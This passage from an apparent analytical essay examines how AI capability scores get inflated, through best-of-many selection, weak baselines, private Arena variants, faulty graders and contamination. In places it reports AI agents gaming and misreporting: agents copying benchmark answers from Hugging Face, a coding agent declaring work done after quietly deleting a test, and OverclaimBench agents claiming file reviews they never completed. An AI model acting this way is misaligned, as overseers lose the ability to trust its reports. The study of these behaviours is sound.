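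Outside scrutiny has grown too, with similar limits. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Even with full access, the assessors' job would be to assess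 safety, not to check whether the scores in launch posts can be reproduced.

### What a thorough evaluation costs

A backlog of unchecked claims grows only if checking becomes more expensive or claims become more numerous. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents led by Princeton researchers, provides good cost figures. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made 21,730 attempts at tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, using nine models and nine benchmarks. They paid about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a later version of the same data, puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight HAL benchmarks at about $800.

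Those figures cover only the fees for running the models, and labour can cost as much. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take an engineer a week, because each one came with its own data formats, scoring code and software conflicts. At an assumed $4,000 a week, setting up nine would cost $36,000, nearly as much as all the model fees. HAL's shared software cut setup time to hours, and anyone can reuse it. According to the underinvestment argument, the field neglects this kind of engineering, yet one academic project supplied a good deal of it.

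The cost of an evaluation is roughly

S + n × k × c

where S is the setup cost, n the number of tasks, k the number of attempts at each task and c the cost of an attempt. Repeats are necessary because a single attempt per task can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks from one that has a 70% chance on every task. Users would find the first much easier to work with. Five attempts per task cost five times as much as one.

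Longer tasks can raise c faster than their length. Before each step, an agent normally rereads everything that has happened so far. If every step adds m tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), an agent that takes T steps reads

m × T(T + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens per step, that is 420,000 tokens for 20 steps and about 40 million for 200. The task is ten times as long, but the agent reads 96 times as much.

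Applied to the $800 evaluation, leaving setup aside, this gives the following illustrative costs:

| Tasks | One attempt each | Five attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Current length | $800 | $4,000 |
| Ten times as many steps, cost in proportion | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Ten times as many steps, full history reread at full price | About $77,000 | About $383,000 |

Actual costs should fall between the last two rows, because AI companies discount repeated text and agents can condense their histories. The choice of model affects cost just as much, since the price of a million input tokens ranged from $0.10 to $15 among the models in HAL.

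OpenAI, which City AM valued at $300 billion, can easily afford even a $383,000 check. If it skips one, the likely reasons are the delay and the shortage of skilled staff. A university group may be unable to pay that much. So as tasks get longer, independent replication, the kind of check that outsiders have most reason to trust, will probably decline first.

HAL also offers direct evidence of a backlog of like-for-like comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had run at least four of their models with the same harness on only two of their nine benchmarks. Such comparisons cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

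The tools used for checking also need to be checked. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports three errors in HAL, which HAL's maintainers confirmed and disclosed within five weeks. The underlying problem is that agents, simulators and graders all get new versions every few weeks, and a leaderboard collects results from many of them. A program that counts some charges twice still produces a believable dollar figure, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. Verification is therefore a running cost, and a benchmark audited last year may need another audit now.

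### AI agents as auditors

People can't read everything a modern evaluation produces. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. At a normal reading speed, one person working full time would need about 60 years to read them, although much of the text repeats.

AI models can read the logs instead. Kapoor and colleagues used a model to help inspect logs from four benchmarks, and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. They also found that one customer-service agent had been exposed to leaked test data, and they discarded its results. They had already paid for those runs, and the scores alone had not revealed the problem.

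The same method works on real coding sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) describes how Transluce had a model judge 8,600 of them. The model flagged severe overselling, such as an agent declaring a job finished after quietly deleting a test, in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of Transluce's own. Few organisations could afford to pay programmers to read that many transcripts.

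AI has made some audits much cheaper, which should shrink the backlog, but the AI auditor may be wrong or may not have done the audit. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but 51% when each request built on the last, largely because they missed their own mistakes and kept building on them. Telling an agent once that it had failed a request, and letting it try a repair, raised the 51% to 59%.

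OverclaimBench tests whether agents have read what they say they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents five file-review jobs: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security flaws, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the files in each job fitted within the models' memory limits. Each agent did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs.

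The researchers then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
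| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they hid this or failed to mention it. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, a sibling of GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models within a model family were no more honest about incomplete work.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they at least told the user to keep looking. In a further 1,200 runs on six of the models, the researchers required or prohibited handing parts of the job to helper agents. Requiring it led to more complete reviews, but when reviews were still incomplete, agents failed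 to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

The contrast with Transluce's 1.8% is less stark than it looks. Transluce counted only severe cases, across coding sessions of every kind. OverclaimBench uses just five jobs, a small sample, which its makers designed to require thorough reading after simpler jobs failed to produce the behaviour reliably. Transluce's figure is probably the better guide for a typical coding request, but an audit is a long, tedious reading job of the kind OverclaimBench tests.

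An agent's false report about its own work can easily end up supporting a capability announcement. For example, a developer might ask an agent to check a benchmark for broken questions, receive a false report that it examined every question, and unknowingly overclaim by publishing the score as audited.

A fairly cheap safeguard is to have an ordinary program check the log for which files the agent opened, much as Smyth and colleagues did, and to discard incomplete reviews. At the average rate in OverclaimBench, a developer would need about three runs to get one that covered every file. This safeguard wouldn't guarantee a careful audit, since in 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Outsiders can't apply it unless the developer publishes the logs with the score.

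## How reporting the best of many results inflates a score

Even a carefully audited score can mislead if the developer produced ten such scores and published only the highest. Each score may be as likely to fall below the true value as above it, but the highest of the ten will usually be too high.

### From random error to one-sided error

Suppose the company with the bug-fixing assistant has two equally good versions of it, and luck moves each version's score up or down by 2 points. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one version gets lucky, so the higher score is 2 points too high. In the fourth, both versions are unlucky and the higher score is 2 points too low. On average, the higher score is 1 point too high, although neither version's score is biased on its own.

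On real benchmarks, chance typically shifts a score by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of questions. If a developer tests k equally good versions, the best score will on average exceed the true success rate by the standard error times a factor that grows slowly with k and is about 1.54 for ten versions. At a 75% success rate on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the best of ten scores will on average be about 3 points too high. On 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points and the best score will on average be 6.7 points too high.

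| Versions tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | On 500 questions | On 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 points | 6.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.4 points | 9.7 points |

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 example by Smith and Winkler in which someone estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 standard errors, as in the table. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate isn't a mistake. The company loses nothing by launching the version with the highest score, but it shouldn't expect that version to score as high when tested again.

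The table assumes that all versions are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) treats this as the "null hypothesis" case, where all of the bias comes from selection. If one version is far better than the others, it will score highest regardless of luck, and its score will have almost no bias.

If errors are random, a developer that runs one small, noisy test and publishes whatever score it gets will underclaim about as often as it overclaims, so too little checking alone doesn't produce overclaims on balance. Reporting the best of ten exact scores doesn't either, because that score is still exact. Inflation requires both noise and selection, as the amplifier reading of the causal claim predicts. Developers also select when they look for faults only in scores that seem too low.

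### Shared questions and fresh questions

The figures in the table are too high for most real cases, because developers usually test all their versions on the same questions. If the 500 bugs happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't affect which version scores highest. Choosing the highest score therefore inflates the result only through luck that differs between versions. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

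*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how similar the mistakes of 66 image classifiers were on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the inflation from 3.0 points to 1.9 on 500 questions and from 6.7 to 4.2 on 100. Versions of a single language model may be even more alike, but their answers are also somewhat random, and because that randomness is separate for each version, it lowers the correlation.

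The company can remove the bias by testing the winner again on new bugs. The winner was lucky on the first 500 bugs, but that luck doesn't affect its score on the next 500. If all ten versions really fix 75% of bugs, the winner's second score will average 75%, whatever its first score was. This takes one run beyond the original ten, plus the work of collecting new bugs.

The company has to test the winner on new bugs, because the winner may suit the old ones unusually well. It also has to publish the second score even if it is disappointing, because going back to try the runner-up would be selecting again.

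### Image classification, where reuse did little harm

If selection inflates scores, the scores on a benchmark that thousands of researchers have used for a decade should be badly inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller pictures. They built new test sets from the same image sources, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

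Accuracy on the new tests was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that reuse of the old tests was an unlikely cause of the drop. If a decade of selecting models by their scores on the old tests had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, since their makers had the most opportunity to tune them to those tests. Instead, models with higher scores on the old tests generally lost less. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

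This is good evidence against a general claim that reusing a test ruins it. It is also what we should expect from a test as large as the old ImageNet one, which has 50,000 images. At 75.6%, the average accuracy of Mania and colleagues' 66 models, the standard error is only 0.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good, unrelated models would score just 0.6 points above its true accuracy. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test more than 250,000 such models and still be 95% sure that every score was within a point of the truth. This assumes that nobody uses earlier results to design later models. In theory, doing so could inflate scores much faster, but that inflation doesn't seem to have happened on ImageNet.

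Many of the tests in today's announcements are far smaller. OpenAI's test of recent software flaws includes 20 flaws, and each year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 problems.

### Small tests and lucky runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined how much luck affects scores on such small tests. They ran nine small open models 20 times each on the 2024 AIME and two other sets of mathematics problems, changing only the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices as it writes. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest swings on AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

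DeepSeek's small model R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 28.7% on the 2024 problems over ten runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The best of ten runs would therefore score about 36%. DeepScaleR, the most successful attempt to improve the model through further training, averaged 37.0%. So someone could run the original model ten times, report only the best run, and appear to have matched the best real improvement without training anything.

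Varying the settings also produces more results to choose from. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on five computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under one standard procedure, and many of the reported gains shrank or disappeared. The three Open-RS models, trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, were originally reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, none of them significantly better than R1-Distill 1.5B's 28.7%. Two other models improved on the 2024 problems, but their gains mostly did not carry over to the 2025 problems. Purely random errors in the original results should have led to about as many gains growing as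 shrinking.

But lucky runs can't be the whole explanation, because the Open-RS team had averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which removes most of the luck from random answers. Differences in settings, or in how the team tested the original model, are more likely causes. Some of the claimed gains held up, including DeepScaleR's and those of several models trained on worked solutions from stronger models. One of these, OpenThinker, scored 30.5%, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from.

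Readers could discount lucky results if researchers reported how uncertain their results were, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that most don't. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and only 16.0% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentage is uncertain because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review covers academic papers, not company launches, but these papers define many of the tests that launches rely on. Adding an error bar takes little work once the scores are in, so it is hard to blame the omission on the work that checking requires.

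### Choosing what to compare with

A researcher can also inflate a score by selecting a weak comparison. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines machine-learning methods for solving the equations of fluid flow. Engineers have solved these equations numerically for decades, and the main promise of machine learning is speed. McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning that the papers understated what the standard method could do.

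Some papers compared a fast, rough machine-learning answer with a slow, precise conventional one, although the conventional method is also faster if the user accepts a rough answer. Others used a conventional method that was slow for the problem. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of these comparisons against stronger baselines, and the conventional method performed better in seven. In one case, a reported 1,000-fold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown.

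They also looked for selective reporting, using a second group of 60 papers about a machine-learning technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Both groups dealt with similar equations, so without selective reporting they should have mentioned relative speed about equally often. Abstracts mentioned speed or the amount of computation required in 80% of the papers claiming an advantage, but in only 8% of the papers on the slower technique. Only 12% of the papers on the slower technique mentioned either one anywhere.

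McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of selective reporting, not proof, and they graded the baselines themselves. One cause they name is that many machine-learning researchers don't know which conventional method is fastest, and specialists haven't published enough comparisons. That supports the direct reading, since better benchmarking would help even a researcher with no stake in the result. But McGreivy and Hakim put more weight on researchers' freedom to choose what to test and report in a field that rewards positive results. Papers that reported larger gains were also less likely to have made fair comparisons.

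### Private versions on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selection by AI companies comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates ratings from the votes by assuming that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where π is a model's strength. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

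Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several private versions of a model and published the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it launched Llama 4, Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic labs had none. The later conference version no longer names Meta in its abstract, but adds that the company with 27 versions published one that ranked second.

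To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies or labs between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that their model appeared in fewer contests than its rivals.

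Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test private versions, and that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because picking the highest of many ratings inflates the score even when the differences are within the margin of error. If the margins are the usual 95% ranges, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

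The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation figures are inconsistent. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. In its own simulation, Arena found a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

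In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note accompanying the reply, Arena added that the critics had confused luck with real differences between versions. Helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. Arena has a fair point, because if the versions' true ratings vary as much as luck makes their scores vary, half of the winner's expected lead is real.

Arena's strongest argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, which retests the winning version on new questions. But if the site pools old and new votes, a model with 2,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 since release still has half of the boost it got from luck in private testing. A launch post quotes the rating before most of this correction has happened. Arena partly conceded this by promising that, when a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the rating as provisional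 until it has 2,000 new votes.

In an earlier reply, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer and blogger, argued that companies can still submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, which rewards gaming and hides how the others did.

Private testing can also raise a model's rating in a way that fresh votes don't correct. Each private version collects visitors' prompts, which the developer can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard, the copies beat a reference model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, their scores fell slightly. Arena objected that an AI model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gain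 may not carry over to the leaderboard. If it does, the higher rating would accurately measure how well the model pleases Arena's visitors but would be a poor guide to its other abilities.

### The scores that changed after the Astra launch

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra is a rare case of scores changing in public. The company published the post shortly after 2 p.m. New York time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back up later that afternoon. Forlini, writing in Fortune, compared archived copies and found that the scores on five tests had changed. A copy of OpenAI's page from 5 September shows most of the final figures.

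| Score | First version | Changed to | On 5 September | Did the change favour Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | No |
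| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | No |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | No |

Of the individual figures that changed, four moved in Astra's favour and four against it, though The Next Web judged that the changes went mostly in one direction. The largest changes in Astra's favour were on mathematics tests, which were more prominent because OpenAI's opening paragraphs advertise Astra's mathematics. OpenAI later reversed those changes. The only changes that lasted were a gain of 0.2 points for Astra and gains of 1.5 and 1.9 points for Anthropic's models, so the final table was slightly less favourable to Astra than the first.

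OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. It said it had withdrawn the post for an unrelated reason that it couldn't disclose. Variation of a few points could explain most of the changes, but not the drop of nearly 10 points for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's percentages on that test are consistent with a set of 41 problems, in which case the drop would be four problems.

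The company told Fortune that Sol's 11.5% score on ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and that it was considering going back to 5.5%. Its page now gives 5.5%, but the company says in a footnote that this figure is an artifact of a turn limit that real customers would not face. The test has only 20 flaws, so the two scores differ by little more than one flaw.

Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers who raised the possibility of benchmaxxing, told Fortune that a company can rerun tests very quickly and that better numbers help its marketing. They also complained that the launch document omits the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is more than luck. Chen, of Snorkel AI, attributed the changes to ordinary launch logistics.

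The record fits Chen's explanation better. A company rerunning tests until its numbers improved would have had no reason to raise its rivals' scores or undo its best changes, although press attention may have prompted some of the reversals. A mismatch between OpenAI's pages also suggests carelessness. On 10 September, the Dutch page gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while the Filipino page gave it 90.2%.

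But the archived copies show only what happened after the first version went up, and most selection would happen before that. One score did change before then, from 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published version. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The company does select openly in one way. According to a note under the tables, each score is the maximum at any effort level. Customers can choose an effort level too, so part of the advantage is real, but on a small test the best level will also tend to be a lucky one. Astra scored 39% on the 20 recent flaws. A single run at that score has a standard error of 11 points, and the best of three equally good levels could look up to 9 points better than it is. OpenAI seems to have averaged several runs on that test, since 39% of 20 isn't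 a whole number, and averaging would reduce the effect.

Chen told Fortune that he would like companies to say what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score. Such a disclosure would explain the edits to the Astra post, but readers would also need to know how many runs and settings OpenAI tried before the first version.

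## How faulty tests and test software distort a score

A developer can run a test once, publish the only score it got, and still mislead readers because the test is faulty. Four things can distort the score: the task, the grader, the model's training data and the harness. For the company with the bug-fixing assistant, the task is the bug report the model receives, and the grader is a set of automated checks that the model's fix has to pass. The training data may include the original fix. The harness determines what the model can see and remember while it works.

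| Part | Example of a fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The bug report leaves out something the fix has to do | Too low |
| Grader | The checks reject a correct fix | Too low |
| Grader | The checks accept a half-finished fix | Too high |
| Training data | The model has already read the fix | Too high |
| Harness | The software deletes the model's notes after each step | Too low |
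| Harness | The software contains hints about the answers | Too high |

Half of these faults make a model look worse than it is, so underinvestment in engineering and verification would directly cause overclaiming only if the other half outweighed them.

### How grading errors add up

Suppose a model truly solves a share p of the tasks. The grader wrongly rejects a share a of its right answers and wrongly accepts a share b of its wrong ones. Then

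measured score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a model solves 60% of tasks, a strict grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones gives it a score of 56%, an underclaim. A lenient grader that rejects only 2% of right answers but accepts 15% of wrong ones gives it about 65%, an overclaim.

Whether grading errors raise or lower a score depends on the model as well as the grader. A grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones turns a true score of 20% into 23%, but a true score of 90% into 86%. A weak model gives mostly wrong answers, so most of the grader's mistakes raise its score, and the reverse is true for a strong model. The same faulty test can therefore overstate the scores of one generation of models and understate those of the next.

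Grading errors also shrink the differences between models. The formula can be rewritten as b + (1 − a − b)p, so with the strict grader above, a real improvement of 10 points is measured as 8.5. This holds only if the grader has the same error rates for both models, which it won't if one of them has learned which features get an answer marked correct.

A developer can get a rough estimate of b with little effort by submitting answers that are obviously wrong, such as blank ones. Estimating a is harder, because someone has to produce right answers that differ from the reference solution and recognise them as right. Submitting the reference solution itself reveals little about which right answers the grader rejects. It will nearly always pass, because the same programmers wrote the tests to go with it.

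### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark from 2023 that draws its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix, but not the tests its solution has to pass. The old code fails some of these tests, and the others check that nothing else has broken.

OpenAI tried to clean up this benchmark in 2024. It had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. These reviews, about 5,100 in total, were a lot of checking by the standards of the field. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many faulty problems had survived.

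For this second audit, OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on details of the original solution that a correct fix didn't need.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
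- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One of the 49 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Users had complained that its diagram-drawing program ignored type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name, which isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem another way, or picks another name, fails with an import error before the tests check its diagrams.

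The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full 500. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading model had either solved nearly 97% of the sound problems or passed some of the faulty ones.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so its sample was likely to include tests that were too strict. The audit was likely to miss tests that accept half-finished work, because models pass those, which would leave them among the 362 problems that nobody re-examined. The 59.4% figure therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, and it is weak evidence of how often the grader accepts wrong answers.

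The incentive argument predicts this pattern, in which developers look for faults mainly where scores are surprisingly low. But in the same audit, OpenAI also investigated some suspicious successes and reported evidence against its own model.

### What the models had already read

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and the tests for it required a parameter called edit_only that the problem description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 produced reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and that the solution should include it because hidden tests would check for new behaviour. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if all of them required recalling details like this, that recall added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score.

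OpenAI then checked GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. For each of the 500 problems, it gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original fix, and had it question each model for up to 15 turns to find out what that model had memorized. A separate model rated how much memorized material the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given away the answer.

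For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 correctly described a Django fix, including its new condition, after seeing a snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the new rule for checking usernames when given only the problem's ID.

The probes show that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized. A model may also have memorized a fix that it could have produced anyway, and several of the published examples change only a line or two. A model can be exposed to some of the answers without training on the benchmark itself, because Django's current code contains the fixes.

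If a model would honestly solve a share p of the problems and remembers the answers to a share c, chosen at random, its score becomes

p + c(1 − p)

A model that can fix 70% of bugs on its own and has memorized 10% of the answers scores 73%. Memorization raises the scores of strong models less than those of weak ones, because strong models could already solve most of the problems they memorized.

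Contamination does more damage when the grader is also too strict. Suppose two models can each fix 70% of bugs, but the grader rejects 10% of correct fixes for not using an unstated function name. The first model scores 63%. The second has read the original code, so it uses the expected names and scores 70%. That score accurately measures how many bugs it can fix, but its 7-point lead doesn't reflect greater ability. OpenAI found evidence that models that have seen a problem have the extra information they need to pass tests that demand unstated details.

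Ganhotra cites earlier work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) that found signs of contamination in two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may not come from memorization, since problems that appear often online may be easier.

Developers know about the risk of contamination. OpenAI's April 2026 launch post for GPT-5.5 noted evidence of memorization next to one coding score, and Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 launch that its screens had flagged some of the problems in three coding benchmarks. Ganhotra complains that both companies kept reporting the scores. Private tests reduce contamination, but outsiders cannot examine the questions. This is true of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored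 73.1%, up from 68.5% for its predecessor.

### The replacement lasted five months

When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had tested Pro for contamination and found less than in Verified, but it hadn't yet audited Pro's tasks as it had just audited Verified's. It did so later and published the results in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

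This audit started from all 731 public tasks, not just the ones models failed. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. AI agents inspected each one several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before looking at the automated analysis.

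| | Agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks with tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Even the engineers' higher figure could be too low, since they didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

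Tests that check too little raise scores by accepting incomplete fixes. The other faults, such as overly strict tests and misleading instructions, mostly lower scores. The engineers counted about 69 broken tasks that mainly had lenient tests and 180 that had other faults. The agents counted about 30 and 170. On either count, most faults lowered scores. If these were the only errors in coding scores, failing to check the tasks for faults would lead to underclaims more often than overclaims, contrary to the direct reading.

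But models passed some of the broken tasks. The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can account for at most 69 of these. For the other 36 or more, the model must have guessed or remembered the unstated requirements, unless the engineers labeled some sound tasks as broken. On the agents' lower count, the model still passed at least 56 broken tasks.

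As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its task-by-task verdicts for either audit. With those verdicts, anyone who had kept the results of an earlier test could recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone, at almost no cost. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard provide such an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. The omission is also consistent with the incentive argument, under which developers will neglect the checks that mainly serve outsiders.

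Underinvestment only partly explains faulty tests. OpenAI spent heavily on SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and still missed at least 82 faulty problems. Some faults are hard to see until a capable model produces a correct fix that nobody had thought of and the tests reject it. OpenAI also says newer models made its latest audit practical because they can inspect far more code than people can.

### When a grader accepts wrong answers

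Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two requirements for agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the grader should report success only if the agent completed the task. They concluded that violating these requirements can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse in relative terms.

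Their clearest example is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. After each conversation, the grader compares the company's database with what it should contain. For some requests, such as a refund that the rules don't allow, the database should not change. An agent that does nothing therefore passes those tasks, and it scored 38% on the airline part of the benchmark. In the grading formula, this agent's p is zero, so its whole score is b.

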